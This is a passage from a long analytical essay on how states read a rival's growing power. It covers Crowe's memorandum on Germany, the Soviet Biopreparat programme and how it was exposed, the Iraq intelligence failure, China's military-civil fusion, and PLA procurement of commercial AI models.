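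Crowe saw a flaw in the first explanation, that Germany was following a grand design. If it had been, it should have worked hard to keep Britain friendly until its fleet was ready, yet it had spent years picking quarrels. He therefore took German rudeness as evidence against a grand design. His reasoning fits the idea that a calculating state would behave well while it grew.

Crowe concluded that Britain did not have to decide whether Germany was seeking dominance or expanding peacefully. Peaceful expansion could turn into a bid for dominance at any stage, and a Germany that became dominant without planning to would be just as formidable. In either case, he wrote, Germany "would clearly be wise to build as powerful a navy as she can afford". On his reasoning, Britain could not infer Germany's aims from its warships, even though warships are among the easiest weapons to recognise.

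Crowe thought Britain should accept Germany's growing trade and shipping, and even its fleet, because trying to dictate the fleet's size would only encourage Germany to build. He wanted Britain to build two ships for every German one and to resist firmly when Germany harmed British or allied interests. He feared a single state with both the greatest army and the greatest navy, and German factories mattered to him mainly because they might make that possible.

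Thomas Sanderson, who had retired the year before as the Foreign Office's most senior official, replied in February. He thought Crowe had made German policy look like an "unchequered record of black deeds". He did not find Germany's restlessness surprising, because the country had been united for only 35 years and had powerful neighbours on both sides. He suggested that the British Empire might look to a foreigner like a giant sprawled across the globe, with gouty fingers and toes, who screamed whenever anyone came near them.

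Sanderson believed that a great and growing nation could not be repressed, and that it would be a misfortune if Britain opposed German expansion everywhere. Crowe filled the margins with objections to Sanderson's account of past disputes, but wrote beside the final paragraph that he had said practically the same. Both men were willing to let Germany grow. They disagreed mainly about whether its past conduct showed hostility and whether its manners would improve.

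The foreign secretary, Edward Grey, called Crowe's paper "most valuable" and sent it to the prime minister and other senior ministers. Sanderson's successor, Charles Hardinge, showed the reply to Crowe and Grey but did not intend to do anything more with it. Crowe's more suspicious interpretation therefore reached more policymakers, although this does not show that it changed their minds.

### Germany and Russia

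German leaders had a similar fear of Russia. Their war plan relied on defeating France while Russia was still moving its army across a vast country with few railways. Every new line towards the west weakened the plan, including lines that carried grain in peacetime. Some lines were openly military, since France made its loans conditional on Russia building railways that would speed up mobilisation.

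In July 1914 the German foreign secretary, Gottlieb von Jagow, wrote to his ambassador in London that Russia would be ready to strike in a few years. He expected that by then it would have its strategic railways and its Baltic fleet, and could crush Germany by sheer numbers. According to the diary of Kurt Riezler, an adviser to the German chancellor, the chancellor described Russia as a growing nightmare that month, although historians dispute whether Riezler later rewrote those entries.

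The economic evidence for this fear was weaker than Jagow's letter suggests. Russian industry was growing quickly, but on Bairoch's figures Russia's share of world manufacturing fell slightly between 1900 and 1913 because other countries grew faster. Mearsheimer describes the Russian economy as anaemic until at least the 1920s, with relatively little latent power. German leaders may have extrapolated too far from Russia's population, railway building and recent growth. They were also alarmed by Russia's plans for a much larger army, not just by its economic growth.

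Fearon uses this case to illustrate the commitment problem. Even without attacking, a stronger Russia could have pursued a more aggressive policy in the Balkans, where Germany's ally Austria-Hungary had the most to lose. Russian leaders might have wanted to promise restraint, but he argues that such a promise would have been so clearly unenforceable that it was not worth proposing.

### Two rises that caused less fear

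The United States overtook Britain in manufacturing before Germany did and by a far larger margin. British writers worried about American goods flooding their market, but the British government made a series of concessions. In a 1901 treaty it gave up its claim to a share in any Central American canal, and it then reduced its naval forces in American waters.

British ministers understood that American wealth could become naval power. In 1901 Lord Selborne, the minister in charge of the navy, wrote privately that the United States could easily afford a fleet as large as Britain's, and then a larger one. He concluded that Britain should avoid a quarrel with the Americans if possible. By 1914 the American navy had three-quarters of the German navy's tonnage, but Britain still did not treat the United States as a likely enemy.

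American alarm at Japan in the 1980s also remained mostly economic. Japanese firms had taken a large share of the markets for cars, televisions and memory chips. In some polls, more Americans were worried about Japan's economy than about the Soviet armed forces. The Pentagon feared dependence on Japanese chips and helped pay for Sematech, a research consortium of American chip makers. In 1987 Fujitsu abandoned its bid for Fairchild Semiconductor after opposition in Washington, and the Reagan administration put 100 per cent tariffs on some Japanese electronics.

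Officials therefore saw chips as a military matter, but they responded with tariffs, subsidies and limits on investment, while American troops remained in Japan to defend it. Mearsheimer does not count Japan as a great power, despite its wealth, because it had small armed forces and depended on the United States for security.

### Possible explanations for the difference

A rival's form of government may affect how others view its growth. Crowe traced German ambitions to Prussia's history of conquest, while British politicians often described Americans as cousins who shared their institutions. Japan in the 1980s was a democracy. But the political scientist Ido Oren argued in 1995 that judgements about a rival's government can result from a rivalry as well as cause it. He showed that American scholars, including Woodrow Wilson, had admired Imperial Germany's government before relations worsened,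 and that Americans later came to see it as an autocracy.

Geography provides a simpler explanation for the British case. Germany had one of the world's strongest armies and based its fleet across the North Sea from Britain, while the United States had a small army and was on the other side of the Atlantic. The ocean also made it hard for Britain to defend Canada, so some of Britain's goodwill towards the United States may have come from weakness, since a state that cannot stop a rival's rise has good reason to stay on friendly terms with it.

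The alliance between the United States and Japan explains much of why Americans responded peacefully to Japan's economic growth. The United States had bases in Japan and a close view of its forces, and Japan would have needed years to turn its wealth into forces of its own that could challenge the United States. But an alliance isn't necessary for a peaceful response, because Britain responded peacefully to American growth in 1900 without one.

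The political scientist Dale Copeland argues in *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015) that a state which depends on foreign markets and materials will tend to be peaceful if its leaders expect access to continue, and much more willing to fight if they expect to lose it. This helps explain why heavy trade between Britain and Germany did not prevent their rivalry. The argument also fits the 1980s, when Japan and the United States argued about the terms of trade but neither expected the other to cut off trade.

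Crowe thought other countries would tolerate a free-trading Britain's command of the sea more readily than a protectionist state's, because Britain would still let them trade. Copeland's theory mainly explains the fears of the state that depends on trade, so it explains German anxiety over foreign supplies better than British anxiety over German ships.

The cases show that a government can recognise a rival's latent power and still choose not to treat it as an enemy. But they cannot establish which factor mattered most, because the United States differed from Germany in its government, its distance from Britain and the size of its army all at once.

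### If one economy grew much faster

The British had decades to adjust to Germany's rise. If one economy grows by 4 per cent a year and another by 2, the ratio between them takes about 36 years to double. If AI raised those rates to 30 and 10 per cent, it would double in about four years. Powell (2006) finds that several commitment problems share the same basic mechanism, which is a large and rapid shift in power. Growth at these rates could produce such a shift before a neighbour had time to find allies, build defences or learn how the richer state would behave.

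Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) considers whether a leader in AI could dominate the world economy without attacking anyone or breaking any international norm. When two countries grow at the same steady rate, the ratio between the sizes of their economies stays constant. But if AI can do most work, a country can invest its output in more AI and robots, which produce still more output, so its growth rate may rise as its economy gets larger.

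Forethought illustrates this with a hyperbolic equation, *Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)*, in which *Y₀* is a country's starting output, *t* is time and *k* sets the speed of growth. If one country starts with an economy 25 per cent larger than its rival's and initially grows by 4 per cent a year, its economy is 2.25 times the size of its rival's after 20 years and more than seven times the size after 24. The equation eventually gives infinite output, so it can describe only a limited period. Forethought acknowledges that most economists do not expect AI to speed up growth significantly.

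Trade makes it harder for one country to outgrow the others. If the rest of the world trades freely, it acts as one larger economy, so a country would need more than half of world output to outgrow it. The United States produces about a quarter. Forethought thinks AI could raise that share to about 70 per cent, by analogy with Britain's rise in the Industrial Revolution. Forethought also notes that the United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output.

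A leading country might not outgrow the rest because others would copy its technology, which is the objection Forethought takes most seriously. AI companies would also want to sell abroad, where most of the world's workers and factories are. An American system might show German workers how to make robots in German factories, and Germany would then have the robots. Forethought tentatively concludes that a leading country could outgrow the rest only through a large, coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading.

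History offers mixed evidence on how fast technology spreads. Coefficient Giving's *The staggering welfare consequences of catch up growth* notes that income per person in Mali was about a fifth of Britain's in 1800 and is about a twenty-fifth today. But Germany, the United States and Japan adopted industrial technology and caught up, and a worried neighbour with a strong industrial base is probably more like them than like Mali. A commenter on the LessWrong version of Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* expects copying to become much harder once AI systems do the research, because no human employees would know the secrets to leak. On this view, even a small country with a long enough head start could pull away.

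In Fearon's model, a rising state can have an incentive to give away or limit some of the sources of its new strength, which could reduce its rivals' fear. Great powers did this when they gained territory and let their rivals make compensating gains. For AI, this might mean sharing technology or letting other countries own the factories that use it. Drexler's hope that everyone will gain from abundance would then depend partly on who controls the means of producing it.

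If Forethought is right about the effort required, a country's trade policy might also reveal something about its aims. A country that only wanted to grow richer would have reason to sell its AI services widely, while one that wanted to outgrow everyone else would have to turn down profitable sales. But a country might also restrict sales out of fear, to keep military technology from its rivals, who could easily mistake its caution for a bid for dominance.

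## Biopreparat: a weapons programme inside civilian biotechnology

Some civilian programmes are fronts for weapons work. The largest known example is Biopreparat, a Soviet organisation that officially developed medicines and other civilian products while running much of the country's biological weapons research. It operated for about 15 years before an insider told foreign governments what it was for. The case is strong evidence for premise 3, and the way the secret came out shows what kinds of evidence can expose a well-hidden weapons programme.

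### A ban without inspections

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. According to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014), Britain's original draft also banned research and provided for inspections, but the United States and the Soviet Union dropped both provisions from the final text. A state could therefore lawfully study dangerous diseases, and the convention, unlike the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, did not give inspectors the right to check whether that research led to weapons.

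Soviet leaders decided to expand their weapons programme at about the time their diplomats were negotiating the ban. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) describes two edicts. The first, a top-secret edict in 1971, gave priority to military biotechnology and ordered the creation of Biopreparat, which took shape in 1973–74. The second, in 1974, promoted biotechnology in medicine, agriculture and industry.

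Yuri Ovchinnikov, a prominent biochemist, did much to persuade the Soviet leadership to back the programme. He feared Soviet biology was falling far behind the West's. He supposedly said that the Communist Party's Central Committee would pay nothing for ten new drugs but would fully support one new weapon. Whether or not he did, several former weapons scientists told Zilinskas and Leitenberg that Ovchinnikov had no personal interest in weapons and used them to win money and influence. If they were right, an outsider could have understood Ovchinnikov's motives correctly and still misjudged what the state was building.

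Biopreparat had more than 30,000 staff at its height, according to Rimmington's *The Soviet Union's Invisible Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2021). The whole Soviet programme, which also involved the ministries of defence, agriculture and health, employed about 65,000 people, according to *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a Strategic Studies Quarterly review of Leitenberg and Zilinskas's 2012 history. Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities, as well as a test site on an island in the Aral Sea.

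### Why the cover worked

Alibek, who was Biopreparat's first deputy chief, calls it "the Soviet state pharmaceutical agency" in his memoir *Biohazard*. This was partly true, since its factories made civilian goods such as antibiotics and biological pesticides. Rimmington interviewed British bioscience companies that had dealt with the organisation. Jervis points out that a railway line without freight looks military, but Biopreparat would not have looked military by a similar test because it had real civilian production.

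Biopreparat's equipment also revealed little about its purpose. Many of the same machines can grow microbes for vaccines or for weapons, and a laboratory that handles dangerous diseases has to contain them whether its staff want a cure or a weapon. A visitor who saw expensive containment equipment in a medical institute would have found it consistent with the cover story.

Zilinskas reports that the programme was classified as more secret than nuclear weapons, because the treaty had made it illegal. The Soviet government also restricted what each person knew about it. Even Biopreparat's managers were not cleared to know about high-level decisions on weapons. Many employees could therefore have answered a foreigner's questions honestly without revealing what their work was for.

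The Soviet Union held much of its capacity to make weapons in reserve. At least seven or eight plants were ready to begin large-scale production within a year of an order from Moscow, which would come if the leadership expected a major war. Until then they could stand idle or make civilian products. Spare capacity broke no rule by itself, and the plan to use it for weapons was in a government office. Because the Soviet Union had in effect done most of the conversion in advance, outsiders could see very little until the last year before production.

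### What Sverdlovsk revealed

In April and May 1979, at least 68 people died of anthrax in Sverdlovsk, a city in the Urals that was closed to foreigners. Compound 19, a nearby biological facility, belonged to the armed forces rather than to Biopreparat. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) contains American intelligence reports that show how analysts came to connect the outbreak to the facility.

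The first public report appeared that October in a Russian-language newspaper in Frankfurt. The CIA initially thought there was too little evidence to blame a weapons facility. Analysts then went back to satellite images and communications intercepted that spring, before anyone knew what to look for. They found signs of roadblocks and decontamination trucks around the compound and of a visit to the city by the defence minister. These signs were some of the most useful evidence, and by about 1980 the CIA considered the case circumstantial but "compelling".

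Soviet officials insisted that the victims had eaten contaminated meat. This was believable because anthrax occurred naturally in the region and vets had reported sick animals before doctors reported sick people. The CIA asked Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, to examine its evidence. He doubted the intelligence sources, who were mostly passing on what they had heard from Soviet doctors. An American professor who had lived in Sverdlovsk at the time had also noticed nothing unusual. After Soviet scientists presented their account in the United States in 1988, Meselson called it "completely plausible and consistent" with what was known about anthrax.

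The Reagan administration also damaged Washington's credibility in the 1980s by claiming that Soviet allies in Southeast Asia were attacking people with a toxin known as "yellow rain". Investigators, Meselson among them, eventually found the claim unsubstantiated, which made it easier to dismiss a true accusation about a different weapon.

The dispute over the cause ended only after the Soviet Union collapsed. Meselson led a team to Sverdlovsk in 1992, where Russian doctors showed them tissue from the victims' autopsies. The team returned in 1993 to work out where each victim had been. *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (Meselson et al., 1994) reported that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow zone downwind of the military facility, and that livestock had died farther along the same line. The paper concluded that the anthrax had escaped from the facility.

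The purpose of the facility was harder to establish. Meselson estimated that the release had been very small, so it could have come from defensive research, which the convention allows. American weapons specialists thought the release had been far larger. Fifteen years after the accident, people who agreed on the source of the anthrax could still disagree about whether the release proved a violation.

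In 1986, without waiting for proof, the US Defense Intelligence Agency argued publicly in *Soviet Biological Warfare Threat* that the Soviet effort was too large for any defensive or peaceful purpose. The agency was right, and if anything it underestimated the programme, but it had no witness from inside the civilian institutes.

### What the defectors added

Vladimir Pasechnik directed one of those institutes, in Leningrad. In late October 1989 he defected to Britain and described Biopreparat's organisation, its scale and its work on genetically engineered diseases. The programme he described was reportedly ten times larger than Western agencies had suspected. He knew what his own staff were doing and how their work fitted into the wider programme, which satellite photographs of the buildings could not show.

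Internal papers published in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) show how the Soviet government reacted. In January 1990 the Foreign Ministry suggested giving the Americans some information about Sverdlovsk. The defence minister objected that this would contradict years of denials, and a deputy foreign minister withdrew the suggestion the next day. On 14 May the British and American ambassadors formally protested about the programme. Lev Zaikov, the Politburo member responsible for military industry, then sent the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, a highly selective account of it. Hoffman concludes that Soviet officials were lying to each other as well as to foreigners.

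Leitenberg is certain from the same archive that Gorbachev knew the programme was illegal, though he agrees that the military habitually lied to Gorbachev. American and British leaders and officials pressed Gorbachev and his foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, about the programme up to 15 times between May 1990 and July 1991. Slides from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2011) record a conversation in March 1991 in which the American secretary of state, James Baker, told Gorbachev that the programme was "colossal", and Gorbachev asked whether it might all be fantasy.

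In his talking points for a meeting with Baker in August 1990, published as *Biological weapons*, Shevardnadze had already denied that the Soviet Union had biological weapons and offered visits to every facility the Americans had named. He also invited American scientists to work in them. An innocent government might have said the same. The offer was less risky than it appeared, because Soviet officials could negotiate the terms and prepare the sites before anyone arrived.

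The first visits took place in January 1991, after long negotiations, and the British and American experts left more suspicious than when they arrived. This suggests that even a managed visit can be informative. But the experts had Pasechnik's account to guide them, and without it they might not have known which buildings to ask to see or which answers to doubt.

Alibek, then called Kanatjan Alibekov, left for the United States in 1992. He had helped to run the whole organisation, not just one institute as Pasechnik had, so he could confirm Pasechnik's account and explain how research, testing and production fitted together. The University of Kent's *Biopreparat* credits the two defectors with revealing the programme's full extent.

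Boris Yeltsin, the new Russian president, had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk during the outbreak. In February 1992 he admitted to President George Bush that the American accusations were correct. He repeated this publicly in May and promised to end the programme. More defectors reported that work was continuing, so in September the United States and Britain got Russia to agree, in a joint statement, to open its military biological sites. Russian negotiators then obstructed this *trilateral process* until it ended in 1996.

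Foreign officials had much better access to the former civilian sites. American and European programmes paid to convert these sites to peaceful work, and the officials could then confirm what the staff were doing. Despite the earlier confession, three Defence Ministry laboratories were still closed to outsiders when Leitenberg wrote in 2014, and he thought nobody abroad could know whether weapons work continued there.

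### A renunciation that Soviet officials did not believe

The United States had faced the reverse problem of proving that it had stopped. On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced the end of the country's offensive biological weapons programme. Workers destroyed the stockpile over the next few years in front of American and foreign journalists, and the government began turning former weapons laboratories over to cancer research. Destroying the stockpile was stronger evidence than a promise, because a state that planned to use the weapons soon would have been reluctant to destroy them.

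In August 1972 the Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, led a small delegation to one of the sites and complained that the visit was superficial. Former Soviet weapons scientists told Leitenberg and Zilinskas that they all had to attend briefings by the KGB, the Soviet security service. The KGB claimed that the Americans had closed their military laboratories but were continuing the programme in universities and private companies, an arrangement that closely resembled what the Soviet Union was doing itself. Showing visitors an empty laboratory could not refute this, because the KGB already claimed that the military laboratories had closed.

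Some of the disbelief may have been insincere. Zilinskas thinks the most senior intelligence officers must have known the truth, but that military intelligence often exaggerated American abilities because it wanted money for Soviet weapons. He also believes Soviet officers misread American publications. When an American army journal published an article on biological weapons in 1970, they probably assumed that the government endorsed it, as would have been the case in the Soviet Union.

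From 1965 the FBI and the army fed Soviet intelligence false information about chemical and biological weapons, and after Nixon's announcement a double agent reported that secret offensive work was going on. Senior American officials found out and stopped the operation in 1971. Leitenberg and Zilinskas's history suggests that such stories may have led the Soviet Union to expand its anthrax programme, according to Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012). Leitenberg later judged, based on interviews with Soviet officials and scientists, that the stories did not affect the decision to violate the treaty. He also notes that Soviet intelligence never identified where in the United States the supposed work was taking place.

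Nixon's renunciation therefore only partly supports premise 4. It was genuine and required a real sacrifice, and it failed to change Soviet policy, but some of the people judging it had reasons to reject any evidence. More open access might have persuaded others. In December 1991 a Soviet team that included Alibek toured former American weapons sites, and he later said that what he saw convinced him the American programme had ended.

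### Iraq and the opposite mistake

Biopreparat may give states reason to suspect any civilian biology that a hostile government controls, but the invasion of Iraq in 2003 shows the danger of taking that suspicion too far. In October 2002 American intelligence agencies stated that Iraq had biological weapons and was running a larger programme than before the Gulf War of 1991. In February 2003 the secretary of state, Colin Powell, told the United Nations that Iraq was making biological agents in mobile laboratories. He relied heavily on an Iraqi engineer in Germany, code-named Curveball, who had invented his story.

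Iraq's own deception had caused much of the suspicion. In the early 1990s it claimed that Al Hakam, its main biological weapons plant, made animal feed. It admitted to its weapons programme only in 1995, and UN inspectors had the plant destroyed the next year. But the Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the invasion, concluded in 2004 that Iraq had apparently destroyed its biological weapons in 1991 and 1992, and it found no sign of a renewed programme. It also concluded that two captured trailers, which American analysts had identified as mobile weapons laboratories, were almost certainly for making hydrogen for weather balloons.

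UN inspectors had returned to Iraq in November 2002 and visited more than 300 sites by mid-February without finding such weapons. This should have lowered suspicion by an amount that depended on how likely the inspectors were to find a programme if one existed. To use invented figures, suppose a government is 90 per cent sure of a hidden programme and thinks inspectors have a 30 per cent chance of finding it. If they find nothing, Bayes' rule lowers its estimate only to 86 per cent. With an 80 per cent chance of detection, the estimate falls to 64 per cent. A government that attributes every clean inspection to skilful hiding is in effect setting that chance at zero, so no clean inspection can lower its estimate. The US Senate's intelligence committee found in 2004 that American analysts had reasoned in much this way, attributing missing evidence to Iraqi deception.

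Human sources do not remove the difficulty. Pasechnik and Curveball were both insiders who told Western officials about secret biological weapons, but only Pasechnik was telling the truth. He named institutes that officials could later visit and people they could ask about. A government that hears from an AI engineer about a secret military project will need similar details that it can check.

### What carries over to AI

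A government could hide military AI in each of the ways Biopreparat hid its weapons work. The data centres would suit both civilian and military work and have real customers. Engineers who trained a general model might never learn who later adapted it for the armed forces. A government could also switch a large reserve of commercial computing to military work in much less than the year the Soviet plants needed.

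A secret military AI programme would probably need fewer people than Biopreparat did. If Biopreparat employed 30,000 people throughout the 15 years before Pasechnik defected, its rate was one major defection per 450,000 person-years. At that rate, a secret AI team of 300 would average one defection every 1,500 years. That figure is far too high, because most of Biopreparat's staff knew too little to expose it and the Soviet Union made it hard to leave, while AI specialists often travel and change employers. But a smaller team has fewer potential defectors, and a government could shrink it further by using AI systems to write code and run experiments.

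Written records might partly make up for the missing witnesses. Hoffman's documents survived because Vitaly Katayev, a Central Committee official, collected them, but they became public about 20 years too late to serve as a warning. An AI project also produces records, including training logs, chip orders and lists of users. An insider or a foreign hacker could copy them in minutes, but the project's managers could delete them just as quickly, whereas the Soviet Union could not easily get rid of a laboratory.

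There is also no close equivalent of the Sverdlovsk accident for most military AI. A cyber weapon may leave code on a victim's network for investigators to study, but a model that plans supply routes or analyses intercepted messages can run without leaving evidence outside the building.

The law is also different. The convention bans biological weapons outright, so once outsiders knew what Biopreparat was for, they knew the Soviet Union had broken it. Most military uses of AI are legal, and a government might readily admit that some of its data centres serve the armed forces. Its neighbours would still want to know how much computing the armed forces used and how good the results were, and a defector from one laboratory might be able to answer only for that laboratory.

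## China's military-civil fusion and how Washington reads Chinese AI

China's leaders say openly that they want civilian industry to strengthen the armed forces, whereas the Soviet government kept Biopreparat's purpose secret. Their policy of *military-civil fusion* aims to join civilian and defence research, industry and infrastructure. American officials cite it as a reason to treat Chinese technology companies as part of China's military. Public evidence shows much more about what the Chinese state wants from these companies than about what they do for the armed forces.

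### How the policy developed

In an Oxford master's thesis, *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race*, Kot (2025) traces military-civil fusion to 1956, when Mao Zedong urged arms factories to use equipment that could also make civilian goods. In the 1980s Deng Xiaoping sent arms makers into consumer markets to help the economy grow, and by the end of the 1990s civilian products made up more than 80 per cent of the defence sector's output. Some of today's technology companies date from this period, including Huawei, whose founder, Ren Zhengfei, had come to Shenzhen with the army's engineering corps.

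The American victory in the 1991 Gulf War convinced Chinese officers that future wars would depend on information technology. China's arms makers could not supply all of this technology, and by the 2000s civilian companies had become more innovative than they were. The government formally allowed private companies to compete for defence contracts in 2005, and President Hu Jintao introduced the term "military-civil fusion" in 2007.

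Xi Jinping made military-civil fusion a national strategy in 2016, and the government set up a central commission to coordinate it the following year. China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), had opened a website in 2015 to advertise their contracts. The 2017 national AI plan called for technology to move both ways between the civilian and military sectors. Officials now use the term "military-civil fusion" less often, but in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) see no change in Beijing's goals for the defence sector.

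State investment funds also support the technologies the strategy depends on, although much of their money goes to ordinary commercial firms. Kot cites research finding that government venture capital funds had invested $912 billion, 23 per cent of it in 1.4 million AI-related firms. Of the AI firms that received both government and private venture capital, 71 per cent got the government money first. An outsider can therefore infer little about a company's military work from its state funding.

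### What the state can require of a company

A 2017 Chinese law requires organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with national intelligence work, and to keep what they know about it secret. Together with a broad 2015 national security law, it leaves companies little legal room to refuse. However, the 2017 law concerns intelligence and does not itself order anyone to build weapons.

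The Communist Party also influences companies in less formal ways. Since 2018 every company listed on a Chinese stock exchange has had to set up a party cell. State bodies have bought "golden shares", often a 1 per cent stake, in subsidiaries of Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. One stake let the internet regulator name a director of ByteDance's main Chinese business, who can reportedly veto decisions about content. Some scholars think the party has changed what private companies say more than how they operate, but Kot points out that even the appearance of party control makes foreign governments suspicious.

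On 28 August 2026 China's legislature expanded the state's crisis powers by revising the National Defence Mobilisation Law, which already let the government requisition civilian assets in a national security crisis. The revision took effect on 1 October. The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, notes that the government can now invoke the law when China's sovereignty, security or development interests are under "direct threat", which could include situations short of war. The law also now lets the government "expropriate" private property, a term that suggests more permanent control than "requisition".

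The revision emphasises emerging technologies such as unmanned systems. By some estimates China makes about 70 per cent of the world's drones, so the law could give the PLA access to enormous production capacity. But if a government needs a special power to take over a company's factories in an emergency, it does not fully control them the rest of the time. Other countries also have emergency powers over industry, such as the United States' Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president make private companies put defence orders first.

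### Why a country can be hard to read

Kot argues that how easily states can tell civilian from military technology depends on which country has it as well as on the technology itself. Vaynman and Volpe rate technologies on this, and Hickey rates the stages of an AI programme. Neither approach explains why Taiwan's long dominance in advanced chips troubles Washington less than China's recent progress does.

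His theory adds two features of a country's political economy. The first is *state-business relations*, or how far private companies must serve the state's aims. A government that can easily pressure companies can more easily divert their technology to the armed forces. The second is *civil-military integration*, or how far the civilian and defence sectors share technology, factories and staff. More sharing makes a civilian advance more likely to reach the military.

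These features can vary independently, since a state-owned company might make only refrigerators and a private one only missiles. Kot therefore also looks at individual companies, including their defence contracts, owners, subsidies and executives' backgrounds. He expects foreign governments to judge companies one by one as long as doubtful cases seem unusual. If such cases seem normal, or if a blacklisted company can reopen under another name, he expects governments to start restricting the whole country.

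Vaynman and Volpe argue that integration mainly makes inspections riskier, while Kot argues that it also makes a technology's purpose harder to judge. On this view, military-civil fusion puts Chinese AI deeper in the dead zone than the technology alone would.

### From judging customers to restricting a country

To test the theory, Kot compared changes in China's economy with changes in American export policy:

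| Period | China's economy | American policy |
|---|---|---|
| Mao | The state controls business, and military needs dominate the economy | Total embargo until 1971 |
| Deng, Jiang and Hu | Private companies gain independence, while arms makers enter civilian markets | Looser controls |
| Xi | The party tightens its control of business, and fusion becomes national strategy | Tighter controls |

The table makes the comparison look simpler than it is. In the 1980s the United States wanted China to be stronger against the Soviet Union and sold it torpedoes and artillery-locating radar, so it had little reason to care whether a Chinese computer was civilian or military.

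That changed after the PLA killed protesters in Beijing in 1989. Washington banned arms sales but wanted to keep selling commercial technology, so it had to tell civilian customers from military ones. From 1996, for instance, the limit on how powerful a computer could be sold to China without an export licence was more than three times as high for civilian customers as for military ones. A 2007 rule confirmed the general policy of approving exports for civilian use and refusing those that would contribute directly and significantly to China's military capabilities. As late as 2020, American companies sold China about $22.6 billion of goods subject to dual-use controls, nearly 98 per cent of it without a licence.

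Washington put many of the customers it distrusted on the Entity List, which restricts exports to named organisations. By April 2025 the list had 1,065 Chinese entries, just behind Russia's 1,083. The United Arab Emirates came third with 185. Kot used a language model to sort the entries by the government's stated reason and checked doubtful cases himself. Between May 2019 and March 2025, the number of organisations listed for supporting military use in China rose from 132 to 712. These organisations accounted for about two-thirds of the additions in the categories he compared.

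At least 175 of the Chinese entries, about one in six, mention military-civil fusion. In October 2022 the United States went beyond listing individual customers and restricted exports of advanced chips to all of China. Kot sees this as the point when American officials stopped relying on the distinction between civilian and military buyers.

He acknowledges the study's weaknesses. It covers one country's view of another, relies mainly on English-language sources and leaves out how China perceives American companies. Its categories also simplify a great deal, since every state intervenes in its economy to some extent. The most serious weakness is that hostility might explain both things he is trying to connect. A government that already fears China may restrict trade with it and also stop believing that any Chinese company is civilian.

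Kot's ideal test would compare two periods of equal American hostility, with China's economy easier to read in one than in the other. He doubts such a pair exists. He also suggests that hostility and distinguishability affect each other, which is plausible but makes the theory harder to test. Another problem is that he uses the Entity List as evidence both of what American officials believed about Chinese companies and of how strictly they controlled exports. The study shows that American officials increasingly cited military links to justify restrictions, but its evidence that fusion caused the restrictions is much weaker.

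### What the PLA buys

Procurement records come closer to showing what companies do. McFaul, Bresnick and Chou of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. The contracts covered language models, autonomous vehicles, logistics systems and much else.

Of the 3,789 organisations that bid, 1,560 won at least one contract. Among the 338 that won two or more, nearly three-quarters were "nontraditional vendors", companies that report no state ownership, and two-thirds of these were founded after 2010. The nontraditional vendors won 764 contracts, more than either state-owned companies or research institutions did. But 11 of the 15 biggest winners were state-owned companies or research institutions with ties to the defence sector.

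The 2,090 notices that gave a value totaled only $535.5 million, or about $256,000 each, while China spends several hundred billion dollars a year on its military. The number of notices from May through December rose by about a fifth, from 1,039 in 2023 to 1,249 in 2024.

McFaul and colleagues could not see classified contracts, so the largest or most sensitive projects may be missing from their data. They also expect that many nontraditional vendors have informal or hidden ties to the state. They do not claim that fusion policy caused private companies to take part, and the companies had commercial reasons to do so, since a public contract can lead to subsidies and more profitable private contracts. The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI* similarly describes tax incentives and other benefits used to get civilian firms to adapt their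 products. In these cases the state appears to pay companies rather than compel them.

An earlier CSET study of 343 contracts from 2020 also found that most of the PLA's AI suppliers were private companies founded after 2010. About 61 per cent of the 273 suppliers in the study were private. The two studies classify companies differently, so the figures do not show whether the private share has grown.

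### DeepSeek and other commercial models

The PLA can also use a commercial model without buying anything from the company that made it. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, publishes its models' parameters for anyone to download. In February 2025, the state-owned arms maker Norinco presented a military vehicle that used DeepSeek's technology to drive itself. That October, Reuters reported on about a dozen PLA tenders from 2025 that mentioned DeepSeek and one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen. It also reported that researchers at Xi'an Technological University said their DeepSeek-based system could assess 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds. The tenders show only what the PLA wanted to buy, and the researchers' claim does not show that any unit uses their system.

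The South China Morning Post reported in March 2025 that PLA hospitals were using DeepSeek to suggest treatments. A count of military users would include these hospitals, although their doctors do much the same work as civilian doctors.

In June 2025 a senior American official told Reuters that DeepSeek had willingly helped China's military and intelligence services, and that its name appeared more than 150 times in procurement records of the PLA and related organisations. Reuters could not verify the claim of willing help. The mentions do not prove it, because a contractor can build a system on DeepSeek's model without the company's involvement.

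Military use of a model is weak evidence about the company that made it, especially if the model is free to download. In 2024 Chinese researchers, some of them from the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences, described a military chatbot they had built on Llama, a model from the American company Meta. Meta's licence prohibited military use, and nobody suggested that Meta was a Chinese military company. The same academy appears in Anthropic's account of Chinese users who wrote weapons software with Claude.

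### The Pentagon's list

Congress requires the Pentagon to publish a list of Chinese military companies operating in the United States. On 8 June 2026 the Pentagon added Alibaba, Baidu, the carmaker BYD and the robot maker Unitree, and the list grew from roughly 130 names to 188. Tencent had joined it in 2025. To list a company, the Pentagon has to judge that it contributes to China's military or defence industrial base, as Avcıoğlu (2026) explains in *Pentagon adds Alibaba, Baidu, BYD to list of firms allegedly aiding Chinese*. The ban on direct defence contracts took effect at the end of June, according to Tech Times' *Pentagon Bans Alibaba, Baidu, BYD From Defense Contracts June 30* (2026). Listed companies can still do other business in the United States.

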